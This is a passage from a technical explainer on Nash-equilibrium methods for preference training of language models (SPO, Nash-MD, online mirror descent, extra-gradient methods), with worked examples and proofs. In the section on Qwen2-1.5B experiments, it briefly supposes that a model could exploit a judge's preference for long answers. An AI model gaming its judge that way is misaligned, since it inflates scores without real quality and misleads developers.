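Suppose the policy produces four trajectories, and the preference model gives these probabilities that the one in the row beats the one in the column:

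| | A | B | C | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | 0.600 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | – | 0.233 |

The average reward is 0.5. A typical algorithm makes trajectories with above-average rewards more likely, so it reinforces A most strongly and C a little less, leaves B roughly as it was, and discourages D. A gets the highest reward even though C beats it 70% of the time, because A does better against B and D. If the updated policy then produces A twice, C once and D once, C's reward rises to 0.733 and each copy of A gets only 0.567, because the same preferences are now applied to a different set of trajectories.

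The rewards in such a batch always average 0.5, because every win for one trajectory is a loss for another. A developer therefore cannot use the average reward to track progress, as one can with a reward model, and has to test the policy against a fixed opponent instead.

When a robot takes hundreds of actions in an attempt, a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which actions helped. Swamy and colleagues divide the reward equally among all the steps. This does not change which policies are best, and they found that it sped up learning significantly. When there are no prompts, they also sample less by keeping a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100, and comparing each new one with those. The queue does not work for language models, because a response to one prompt cannot be compared with a response to another.

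The number of comparisons also grows quickly with k. Four responses to a prompt require six comparisons and eight require 28, whereas a reward model needs only one evaluation per response. In another departure from the theory, the practical algorithm returns the policy that did best on validation data rather than the average policy that the guarantee covers.

### Experiments with simulated robots

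Swamy and colleagues tested SPO mainly on simulated robots, using formulas in place of human judges. They compared it with a baseline that used a reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons. Both methods could request new comparisons throughout training, and both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network sizes, so only the source of the reward differed. This baseline is stronger than standard RLHF, where the reward model usually stays fixed. When they froze the reward model partway through training, the baseline's results consistently got worse.

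Preferences were transitive in tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, because the trajectory with the higher true reward always won. Averaged over ten runs, SPO matched or beat a reward model on these tasks, even though the existence of a true reward should favour the reward model. When comparisons are easy to get and always correct, estimating scores seems to add little.

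The researchers then added noise to the preferences by reversing a random fraction of the verdicts. SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, which averages out some of the errors, while SPO passed each noisy verdict directly to the policy. A learned preference model might also average out errors, but the researchers left that question open. The tests included an error rate of 30%, at which two independent judges would disagree 42% of the time. By the same calculation, the 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to an error rate of about 16%.

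Another test used preferences about the whole trajectory. The agent had to earn as much as possible while keeping its earnings in the last quarter of the attempt below a limit. An agent that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most four times the limit. To earn more, it has to earn as much as it can for the first three quarters and then hold back. SPO consistently passed this threshold, while the reward model often failed to. But this reward model scored each step from the agent's current state and action, so it could not represent a rule about the last quarter. Reward models for language models read the entire response before scoring it, so SPO's advantage probably does not carry over to them.

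The simplest test of cyclic preferences had three options and three groups of judges, each group with one firm opinion, as in the population described by Munos and colleagues. Varying the group sizes changed the Nash policy, which the researchers could calculate exactly. Over 50 million steps of training, SPO's average choices almost exactly matched this policy, while the policy trained on a reward model typically settled on a single option.

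Another test used cyclic preferences for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. A trajectory lost to any that ended within a certain angle ahead of it, as seen from the starting point, so there was always a better direction to walk in. Other things being equal, ending farther from the centre was better, up to a limit. The exact Nash policy is hard to compute here, but by symmetry it should spread its end points evenly around a circle. The robot achieved this only on average, as its end points moved repeatedly around a circle of radius 10 during training. Both tests of cyclic preferences therefore support the theorem about the average policy, but they provide less evidence about whether any single policy from the run would be hard to beat.

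### When two judges disagree

In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) later tested SPO with two judges who wanted different things. They used Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Both judges preferred shorter paths, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both sets of preferences.

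They compared SPO with a policy trained on a weighted combination of the judges' true rewards, and with their own method, SDPO. SDPO shifts probability from one trajectory to another only if no judge objects. The table shows the change in each judge's average reward, in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward, and how often each judge preferred the new policy's trajectories to the initial policy's.

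| Method | Reward change, judge 1 | Reward change, judge 2 | Win rate, judge 1 | Win rate, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| SPO | +1.80 | −0.22 | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | 69.2% | 72.1% |

Compared with before training, SPO produced much better results for the first judge and slightly worse results for the second. It also produced the largest improvement when Farajzadeh and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally. This fits the theory, since the Nash guarantee holds only on average across judges. SPO kept some variety in its paths and sometimes avoided the grey regions, whereas training on the combined rewards led to a single type of path. The experiment covers one simple environment, which the researchers chose to demonstrate their own method.

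### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments involved text. Swamy and colleagues describe a version of SPO for prompts and note that it reduces to the multiplicative weights update, but they did not test it. Their judges were formulas that could be queried any number of times, so the results do not show how SPO performs with a learned preference model that makes systematic mistakes. Their game also has no KL penalty to keep a policy close to its reference. The Gemma 2 experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied SPO to a language model, but with one prompt and one-word answers.

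SPO is easy to confuse with SPPO, a method with the same full name that Wu and colleagues published a few months later. They describe the two as independent work on the same game. SPO is a general way to turn any no-regret algorithm into a method for finding Nash policies, and its practical version uses win rates as rewards for reinforcement learning. SPPO is a specific training loss for language models. In a footnote to an early version of the SPPO paper, Wu and colleagues distinguished the two by noting that SPO does not deal with efficient fine-tuning of large language models.

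## Why does the latest policy circle the equilibrium?

SPO's guarantee covers the average of all the policies in a training run, but developers normally deploy the latest one. A method has *average-iterate convergence* if the average policy approaches a Nash policy, and *last-iterate convergence* if the latest policy does. The multiplicative weights update has only average-iterate convergence. When preferences form a cycle, its latest policy circles the Nash policy and drifts away from it.

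There are two common ways to measure how far a policy π is from equilibrium. One is the KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π), which can be calculated only if the Nash policy π* is known. The other is the duality gap, which requires only the preference model. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, define it for preference games as

Gap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) = 2 · (max over y of P(y ≻ π) − 1/2).

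The second form follows from antisymmetry and from the fact that no mixture of responses can do better against π than the best single response. A gap of 0.2 means the best opponent wins 60% of comparisons.

### Once around a cycle

Suppose response A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Suppose training starts with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for A, B and C, and step size η = 1. Against this policy, A wins half of its comparisons with itself and all of those with B, so its win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55. The win rates of B and C are 0.35 and 0.60.

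The update multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.55, e^0.35 and e^0.60, then divides them by their sum, Z = 1.657. The new policy is about (0.523, 0.257, 0.220). A was already too common, but it becomes more common still because it beats B. The KL divergence from the Nash policy rises from 0.070 to 0.075. Further updates give the following results, where the last column shows the duality gap of the average of all earlier policies:

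| Updates | A | B | C | KL from Nash policy | Gap, latest policy | Gap, average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.20 | – |
| 1 | 0.523 | 0.257 | 0.220 | 0.075 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.448 | 0.155 | 0.397 | 0.098 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.185 | 0.225 | 0.589 | 0.136 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.114 | 0.550 | 0.336 | 0.188 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.295 | 0.605 | 0.100 | 0.242 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
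| 25 | 0.688 | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.320 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The policy favours A, then C, then B, and after about 25 updates it favours A again, more strongly than at the start. Each update shifts probability towards responses that beat the current policy, but by the time those are common, a different response beats them.

The KL divergence rises at every update, but the duality gap sometimes falls, as it does from 0.42 to 0.22 between updates 11 and 15. A gap that shrinks for a while is therefore weak evidence of convergence. A smaller step size slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With η = 0.1, circling the equilibrium once takes more than 200 updates and raises the KL divergence by about a fifth.

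### Why the latest policy never gets closer

The same thing happens in any preference game with a Nash policy π* that gives every response a positive probability. Substituting the update rule into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − η · P(π* ≻ π_t) + log Z,

where Z is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over responses y drawn from π_t.

Since π* gives every response positive probability, each response wins exactly half the time against π*. So P(π* ≻ π_t) = 1/2, and the middle term is −η/2.

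By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log Z is at least η times the average win rate of responses drawn from π_t against π_t itself. A policy beats itself half the time, so log Z ≥ η/2 and the KL divergence cannot fall. In the example, log Z is 0.505, which exceeds η/2 by the 0.005 that the first update adds to the KL divergence.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from such equilibria, even if the step size decreases over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved a similar result for constant step sizes and showed that the increase in KL divergence depends on the variance of the responses' win rates. This variance is zero only at an equilibrium, so the KL divergence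 grows without limit from any other starting point. Eventually, at least one response always has a probability close to zero, though not always the same one. If the equilibrium is unique and the step size is small enough, the probabilities of at least two responses repeatedly fall close to zero and recover. This would be a serious problem for a language model that learns from its own samples, because it would almost never produce the response it needed to reinforce.

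The drift comes from finite step sizes. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied the continuous-time limit, where the KL divergence stays constant and almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. A finite step follows a straight line where the continuous path curves, so it ends slightly farther from the equilibrium.

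If π* gives some responses zero probability, P(π* ≻ π_t) can exceed 1/2, and the KL divergence can fall. Bailey and Piliouras show that the policy's probability on responses that no Nash policy uses then shrinks to zero, but the policy still moves away from equilibrium among the remaining responses. If one response beats all others, only that response remains, and the latest policy converges to it. Circling is therefore a problem for prompts where no response beats all others.

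### Why the average still converges

The average policy converges because no response can keep beating it for long without becoming too probable. Taking logarithms of the update rule and adding up T updates gives

η · T · P(y ≻ π̄) = log(π_T(y)/π_0(y)) + the sum of log Z over all updates,

where π̄ is the average of the policies before each update. If training starts with n equally likely responses, the first term on the right is at most ln n, since π_T(y) cannot exceed 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities between 0 and 1, says that log Z is at most η/2 + η²/8. Dividing by η · T gives

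P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ ln n/(η · T) + η/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 · ln n/T), where it equals √(ln n/(2T)). This is the O(1/√T) bound given earlier for SPO. In the table, averaging the policies largely cancels their deviations on opposite sides of the equilibrium, so after 25 updates the average policy's gap is about a tenth of the latest policy's.

With a fixed step size, the η/8 term never disappears. As Cheung points out, the standard proof requires either choosing the step size for a known number of updates or reducing it over time, and it does not show whether the average converges otherwise.

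Hoeffding's lemma also limits the increase in the latest policy's KL divergence from π* to η²/8 per update. With the best step size, the total increase over the whole run is at most ln n. The policy therefore cannot drift arbitrarily far from π* during such a run, but it does not get any closer either.

### Why developers do not use the average

Storing every past policy soon requires a lot of space. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints would take up about 14 terabytes. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) note in *COMAL* that using the average policy would require serving all the models at once, and they knew of no one who had done this.

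Averaging the models' weights would avoid this problem, but it does not give the average policy even in the simplest case, where the parameters are log-probabilities. Suppose there are two possible responses, and one policy gives the first 90% of the time while another gives it 50% of the time. The average policy gives it 70% of the time, but averaging the log-probabilities and renormalising gives 75%. In a neural network, the relationship between weights and probabilities is far more complicated.

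Munos and colleagues nevertheless tried a version of this, called Nash-EMA, in which the opponent is a model whose weights are a moving average of past weights. They acknowledge that this averaged model need not match the mixture of past policies, but cite earlier work suggesting it may be a reasonable approximation. On text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge, the averaged model beat the latest one in 66% of comparisons at one averaging rate and 48% at another. Averaging weights can improve a model, but these comparisons do not show that it brings the model closer to equilibrium.

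### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, is an older method that also relies on averages. In each round, each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. For the preference game, the rule is

π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises P(π ≻ π̄_t),

where π̄_t is the average of the first t policies. In the cycle above, a player who starts with A switches to C, then to B, then back to A, in ever longer runs. Each choice is a single response that some other response always beats, but the overall shares approach one third each.

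Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, as it does for this cycle. Wang (2025) disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a game of ten options in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first round.

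Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily small. In one of their games, with 76 options, the gap shrinks as t^(−1/8), so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds. The games have antisymmetric payoffs, so rescaling them gives valid preference games, although the researchers designed them to be difficult. Multiplicative weights avoids this slowdown because it shifts probability gradually instead of jumping to the best reply. With a suitable step size, its 1/√T guarantee holds for every preference game.

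### Does this happen in preference training?

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues simulated several methods on three responses that beat each other in a cycle, with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. In each round, they collected comparisons from the current policy and trained on them. DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost every time, because each round favoured the response that beat the previous round's winner. IPO also cycled. When each round starts from the current policy and uses it as the reference, minimising the IPO loss exactly is the same as a multiplicative weights update. SPPO behaved much like IPO.

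The researchers also trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 rounds. Repeated IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind the other repeated methods after six rounds, while its answers quickly grew longer. The researchers see this as a sign of instability. But a model that exploits a judge's preference for long answers could show the same pattern, so it is not clear evidence of cycling.

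Their step size, η = 500 in this section's notation, was far larger than in the worked example. At that size, an exact update would multiply the odds of a response by about 150 for each percentage point of extra win rate. Three passes over the data probably do not move a real model that far, but such training may still not follow the smooth orbits that theory predicts for small steps.

### Three ways to stop the circling

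One remedy is to anchor the policy to a fixed reference. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed repeated IPO in which each update starts from a geometric mixture of the current policy, with weight α, and a fixed reference policy, with weight 1 − α. They considered a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and a reference policy that gives all three equally often. If all comparisons come from the current policy, the equilibrium is unstable whenever

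α² + a² · η²/3 > 1.

With α = 1 there is no anchor, and the condition holds for every step size. In the worked example, where a = 1/2 and η = 1, the equilibrium becomes stable once α is below about 0.957. With α = 0.9, the first update lowers the KL divergence from 0.070 to 0.062 instead of raising it.

Chen, He and colleagues also simulated these updates on 118 cyclic sets of preferences built from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of model responses. Oscillations were larger on average when the anchor was weaker or the steps were larger, but they varied greatly between sets. The simulation provides little evidence about how common cycles are, because the researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which can itself create cycles.

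Anchoring is especially effective in the worked example because the reference policy is also the Nash policy. Normally they differ, and an anchored method settles somewhere between them. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, uses this kind of anchor and provably converges to the Nash policy of the regularised game.

Another remedy is to anticipate how the opponent will change. An extra-gradient method takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and uses them to update the original policy. In the worked example, this lowers the KL divergence from 0.070 to 0.066. Optimistic methods achieve a similar effect by using the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) proved that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges in the last iterate.

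A developer can also solve a sequence of anchored games, using the solution of each as the reference policy for the next. Each game has a stable solution, and moving the anchor lets the policy approach the Nash policy of the original game.

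## How does Nash-MD make the latest policy converge?

Nash-MD stops the policy from circling by moving it part of the way back to a fixed reference policy before every update. Munos and colleagues designed it for a version of the preference game that penalizes both players for moving away from the reference policy. They proved that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of that game.

### The regularised game

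In the regularised game, the first player's payoff is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ).

Each player's payoff falls by τ times the KL divergence between its policy and μ, and the other player's payoff rises by the same amount. Setting τ = 0 recovers the original game. The two payoffs still sum to one, so a policy still scores exactly 1/2 against itself, and one policy can still act as both players.

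Against a fixed opponent π′, each player faces the same problem as in RLHF, with the win rate P(y ≻ π′) in place of the reward. The best reply is therefore μ · exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ), up to normalisation. At the equilibrium, which this section calls π*, the policy is the best reply to itself:

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, identify this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. If 90% of people prefer one of two responses, the preferred response's win rate is 0.4 higher than the other's against any opponent. With τ = 0.25 and a reference policy that favours neither, the formula gives odds of e^(0.4/0.25), or about 5 to 1, for the preferred response, which is the 83% probability given earlier.

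Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so π* can multiply the odds between two responses under the reference policy μ by at most e^(1/τ), which is about 150 for τ = 0.2 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1. Any response with nonzero probability under μ therefore also has nonzero probability under π*.

The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Existence follows from a minimax theorem that Sion published in 1958, because the payoff is concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's. For uniqueness, suppose p and q are both equilibria. Taking logarithms of the formula for each and subtracting gives

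log p(y) − log q(y) = [P(y ≻ p) − P(y ≻ q)]/τ + a constant.

Now average both sides over responses from p, and subtract the average over responses from q. The left side becomes KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p). The right side becomes

[P(p ≻ p) − P(p ≻ q) − P(q ≻ p) + P(q ≻ q)]/τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2)/τ = 0.

Both divergences must be zero, so p and q are the same policy. The proof by Munos and colleagues relies on the same cancellation. The proof fails without a penalty because the original game can have many solutions. When raters are indifferent between all responses, for example, every policy solves the original game, but only μ solves the regularised game.

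### One update

Each Nash-MD update has two steps. It begins by forming a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

It then applies multiplicative weights to the mixture, with the mixture itself as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

A geometric mixture averages the two policies' log-probabilities, with weight 1 − ητ on the current policy and ητ on the reference policy, and then renormalises. A response that is very unlikely under the reference therefore gets a much lower probability than it would from an ordinary average. For example, if the current policy gives a response half the time, the reference gives it once in a million, and ητ = 0.2, an ordinary average would give it a probability of 40%, while the geometric mixture gives it about 6%.

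The "MD" in Nash-MD stands for *mirror descent*, a family of optimisation methods that includes multiplicative weights. Written as mirror descent, each update chooses the policy π that maximises η · P(π ≻ π_t^μ) − KL(π ‖ π_t^μ). The first term rewards beating the mixture π_t^μ, and the KL term penalises moving far from it.

In the earlier cycle, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Training starts with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for A, B and C, with η = 1 and τ = 0.2. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so the equilibrium does too. The mixture is about (0.466, 0.310, 0.224), and against it A, B and C have win rates of 0.543, 0.379 and 0.578. Multiplying the mixture by e^0.543, e^0.379 and e^0.578 and renormalising gives a new policy of about (0.485, 0.274, 0.241).

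The KL divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.070 to 0.045 with mixing, then rises to 0.048 after the multiplicative update. The update still pushes the policy outward, but the pull towards the reference is stronger. After five updates, the divergence is 0.011 and the policy is (0.372, 0.267, 0.362). Without the mixture, five updates raised the divergence to 0.098.

Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference policy, unlike fictitious play, which needs every past policy. But sampling from a geometric mixture of the two language models is difficult, so practical versions approximate it one token at a time.

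### Why it converges

The proof tracks KL(π* ‖ π_t), the divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium, through both steps of the update.

For the mixing step, taking the logarithm of the mixture gives, for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ π_t^μ) = (1−ητ) · KL(π ‖ π_t) + ητ · KL(π ‖ μ) + log Z,

where Z is the sum that normalises the mixture. If π is the mixture itself, the left side is zero, so log Z equals −ητ · KL(π_t^μ ‖ μ) minus another quantity that cannot be negative. Dropping that quantity and setting π = π* gives the mixture lemma:

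KL(π* ‖ π_t^μ) ≤ (1−ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ητ · KL(π* ‖ μ) − ητ · KL(π_t^μ ‖ μ).

For the multiplicative step, Munos and colleagues use a standard inequality for mirror descent:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_t^μ) + η · [1/2 − P(π* ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η².

The 1/2 is the mixture's win rate against itself. By the inequality, the update moves the policy towards π* to the extent that π* beats the mixture, apart from an error of at most 2η² from taking a finite step.

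Adding the two inequalities puts the win rate and both KL penalties inside the same bracket, where they form the payoff of the regularised game:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + η · [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η².

Here the proof uses the fact that π* is an equilibrium. It scores at least 1/2 against every opponent in the regularised game, including the mixture, so the bracket is never positive. What remains is

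KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

Each update therefore removes a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence and adds at most 2η². Ordinary multiplicative weights has no such shrinking factor. The argument also depends on using the mixture as the opponent, because the mixture lemma produces the mixture's penalty, which combines with the win rate into a single payoff only against that opponent.

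### What the rate costs when τ is small

With a constant step size, repeating the inequality leaves a divergence of up to 2η/τ however long training lasts. Munos and colleagues remove this floor by shrinking the steps. With η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), they obtain

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The proof is by induction. If the bound holds after t updates, the next one leaves at most

(1 − 2/(t+2)) · 8/(τ²(t+1)) + 8/(τ²(t+2)²),

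which is no more than 8/(τ²(t+2)). At the very first update ητ equals 1, so the mixture is simply the reference policy. That erases the starting policy, which is why it does not appear in the bound.

The factor 1/τ² makes the guarantee weak when the penalty is light. Bringing the divergence below 0.01 takes up to 80,000 updates for τ = 0.1 and 8 million for τ = 0.01. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that KL(π* ‖ μ) is at most 1/(2τ), because π* must score at least 1/2 against μ in the regularised game and its win rate can exceed 1/2 by at most 1/2, so the penalty cannot exceed 1/2. A developer who starts from μ has this guarantee without any training. Nash-MD's bound improves on it only after about 16/τ updates, which is 160 for τ = 0.1 and 1,600 for τ = 0.01.

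Some of the bound's size comes from the proof. Hoeffding's lemma, used earlier for the error of multiplicative weights, allows η²/8 in place of 2η². This makes the final bound 16 times smaller, though it still depends on 1/τ². Even the smaller bound is loose in the worked example, where it allows a divergence of 0.181 after one update and the actual divergence is 0.048.

### Online mirror descent, line by line

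A more direct approach is to apply ordinary mirror descent to the regularised game. In each round, this method follows the slope of the regularised payoff at the current policy, which for response y is P(y ≻ π_t) − τ · log(π_t(y)/μ(y)), up to a constant. Written in logarithms, the two updates are almost identical:

- Online mirror descent: log π_{t+1}(y) = (1−ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_t) + constant
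- Nash-MD: log π_{t+1}(y) = (1−ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_t^μ) + constant

Online mirror descent and Nash-MD pull the policy towards the reference by the same amount, and in both the KL penalty measures distance from the mixture. They differ only in the opponent, which is the current policy in online mirror descent and the mixture in Nash-MD. This difference hardly matters in the worked example, since one update lowers the divergence to 0.049 with online mirror descent and 0.048 with Nash-MD.

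The circling described earlier is a property of the unregularised game, and online mirror descent also converges in the last iterate once both players pay a penalty. Shani and colleagues proved this for an algorithm called MTPO, which handles whole conversations. For a single response, their bound is

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (32/(T+1)) · max(1/τ², log²(1/μ_min)),

where μ_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any response. The extra term arises because the slope includes log(π_t(y)/μ(y)), which can be very large for a rare response. For language models it dominates everything else. In the earlier example of 100-token responses, log(1/μ_min) is at least 1,080, and the bound takes about 37 million updates to fall to 1. Nash-MD's bound gets there in 800 updates at τ = 0.1. Munos and colleagues present this independence from μ_min as an advantage of their algorithm.

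The advantage turns out to lie in the analysis. If training starts from μ, each update of online mirror descent shrinks the differences in log(π_t(y)/μ(y)) between responses by a factor of 1 − ητ, and the new win rates add at most η to them. These differences therefore never exceed 1/τ, however rare a response is. In fact, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that exact online mirror descent satisfies

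KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1−ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) whenever ητ + η/(4τ) ≤ 1.

This bound has no error term and does not depend on μ_min. A constant step size is enough, and the divergence shrinks exponentially, which optimisation researchers call *linear convergence*. Antisymmetry removes the error by making the harmful part of each update depend on how far the policy moves in that update. If the step is small enough, the penalties always outweigh the harmful part.

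A similar result already existed for general games. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) takes it from Sokota and colleagues' work on magnetic mirror descent, where the reference policy is the "magnet". Once the step sizes are converted, the update is the same as online mirror descent on the regularised game. The theorem's limit on the step size depends on a constant L, which measures how quickly the win rates can change as the opponent changes. With L = 1/2, which suits payoffs between 0 and 1, the condition is identical to the one Nan and colleagues give.

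### Why Nash-MD needs shrinking steps

Nash-MD cannot match this with a constant step size, because it generally comes to rest in the wrong place. If the policy stops changing, the two steps of the update together imply that the mixture, m, satisfies

m(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m) · (1−ητ)/τ).

This is the equilibrium formula with τ replaced by τ/(1−ητ). The mixture is therefore the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, and the policy is the best reply to that mixture under the original penalty.

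The error doesn't appear in the worked example because the reference policy there is the equilibrium for every value of τ. If the reference policy is instead (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with the same cycle, η and τ, the equilibrium of the regularised game is about (0.426, 0.246, 0.328). Nash-MD settles at (0.429, 0.223, 0.348), a KL divergence of about 0.002 from the equilibrium. An error that small would probably not matter in practice, and a smaller η reduces it further. But exact convergence requires η to shrink towards zero, which slows the later updates.

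Shani and colleagues describe Nash-MD as self-play by the mixture. This is exactly true when the step size is constant, because the mixtures then follow online mirror descent with step size η(1−ητ) and the stronger penalty. So the penalty stops the circling in both algorithms, not the mixture opponent, though the mixture opponent did make the original proof short.

### Faster methods for the regularised game

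Online mirror descent still slows down considerably when τ is small. Its largest permitted step is about 4τ, so each update removes only a fraction of about 4τ² of the divergence. Extra-gradient methods can take larger steps because they measure win rates against a trial update instead of the current policy.

Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to online mirror descent in their method, EGPO. In the worked example, one EGPO update lowers the divergence from 0.070 to 0.041, but it requires calculating the win rates twice. They prove that EGPO converges linearly at a rate of 1 − ητ per update.

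Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, developed a similar method, Nash Mirror Prox, at about the same time. They point out that the guaranteed rate of EGPO gets worse as the number of possible responses grows, which makes it nearly useless for language models. Their own bound does not depend on that number. After N evaluations of the win rates, two per update, the divergence is at most proportional to

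(1+2τ)^(−N/2)/τ.

The same kind of guarantee holds for the log-probability of every response. This is stronger than a bound on the KL divergence, which can be small despite large relative errors on responses that π* rarely gives.

The table shows how many evaluations the bounds require to reduce the divergence to 0.01. These counts hold if training starts from the reference policy, online mirror descent takes the largest permitted steps, and the unstated constant in the bound for Nash Mirror Prox is 1.

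| Method | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, original bound | 80,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Online mirror descent, constant steps | 160 | 21,300 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | 76 | 930 |

Making τ ten times smaller multiplies the requirement by 100 for Nash-MD, by about 130 for online mirror descent, and by only 12 for Nash Mirror Prox. These are worst-case guarantees, and the worked example shows that Nash-MD can converge far faster than its bound. The guarantees also apply to the equilibrium of the regularised game, not the original one. A smaller τ brings that equilibrium closer to a Nash policy of the original game, so the penalty that stabilises training also biases its result.

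### When win rates come from samples

All these rates assume exact updates, but Zhou and colleagues also analyse noisy win rates. They find that noise with variance σ² does not slow EGPO down but leaves a final error proportional to σ²/(ητ²). At a given step size, making τ ten times smaller makes this error a hundred times larger.

Sampling can also miss responses entirely. Nan and colleagues studied INPO, a training method that imitates online mirror descent using comparisons between the policy's own responses. They constructed a game in which the reference policy rarely gives the responses that would reveal its weaknesses. With high probability, the latest policy then stays far from equilibrium until the number of samples reaches the order of e^(1/(4τ)). This number is small for τ = 0.1. For τ = 0.01, there is at least a 90% chance that INPO is still far from equilibrium after 1.8 billion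 samples, although exact updates would need only about 21,300 rounds. Their algorithm, ENPO, avoids this exponential growth in samples by also sampling from a policy chosen to expose the parts of the game that training has covered poorly. The game is a worst case, and it is unclear how closely real prompts resemble it.

The theory also differs from practice because a neural network cannot set the probability of each response separately. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2026) rewrote their earlier paper around this problem as *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which analyses updates to a policy's parameters instead of its probabilities. They proved that simple self-play by policy gradient converges in the last iterate with high probability, but they also found a possible source of instability. To address it, they introduced Nash Prox, which adds a second anchor to keep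 each new policy close to a recent one, and proved that this method also converges.

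## How is Nash-MD run on a language model, and how does online IPO relate to it?

Nash-MD measures win rates against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, so it needs responses from that mixture. With an ordinary average of two language models, this would be easy: pick one model at random and use it to generate the whole response. In the geometric mixture, the probability of a response depends on both models at once:

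m(y) = π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β / Z,

where β is the weight on the reference policy. The numerator is easy to compute for any given response, but Z is a sum over every possible response. Even choosing the first token correctly would mean adding up the numerators of all the responses that begin with it.

Munos and colleagues therefore mix the models one token at a time. At each position, they run both models on the text so far, average their logits with weights 1 − β and β, and sample the next token from the resulting distribution. Logits are the raw scores that a language model converts into token probabilities. This method requires normalising only over the vocabulary, but it does not give the same mixture as combining the probabilities of whole responses.

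### A two-token example

Suppose a response has two tokens, first A or B, then c or d. The current policy and the reference policy both generate A half the time, and after A both generate c half the time. After B, the current policy generates c 90% of the time and the reference policy 10%. With β = 1/2, the mixture weights each response by the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two policies.

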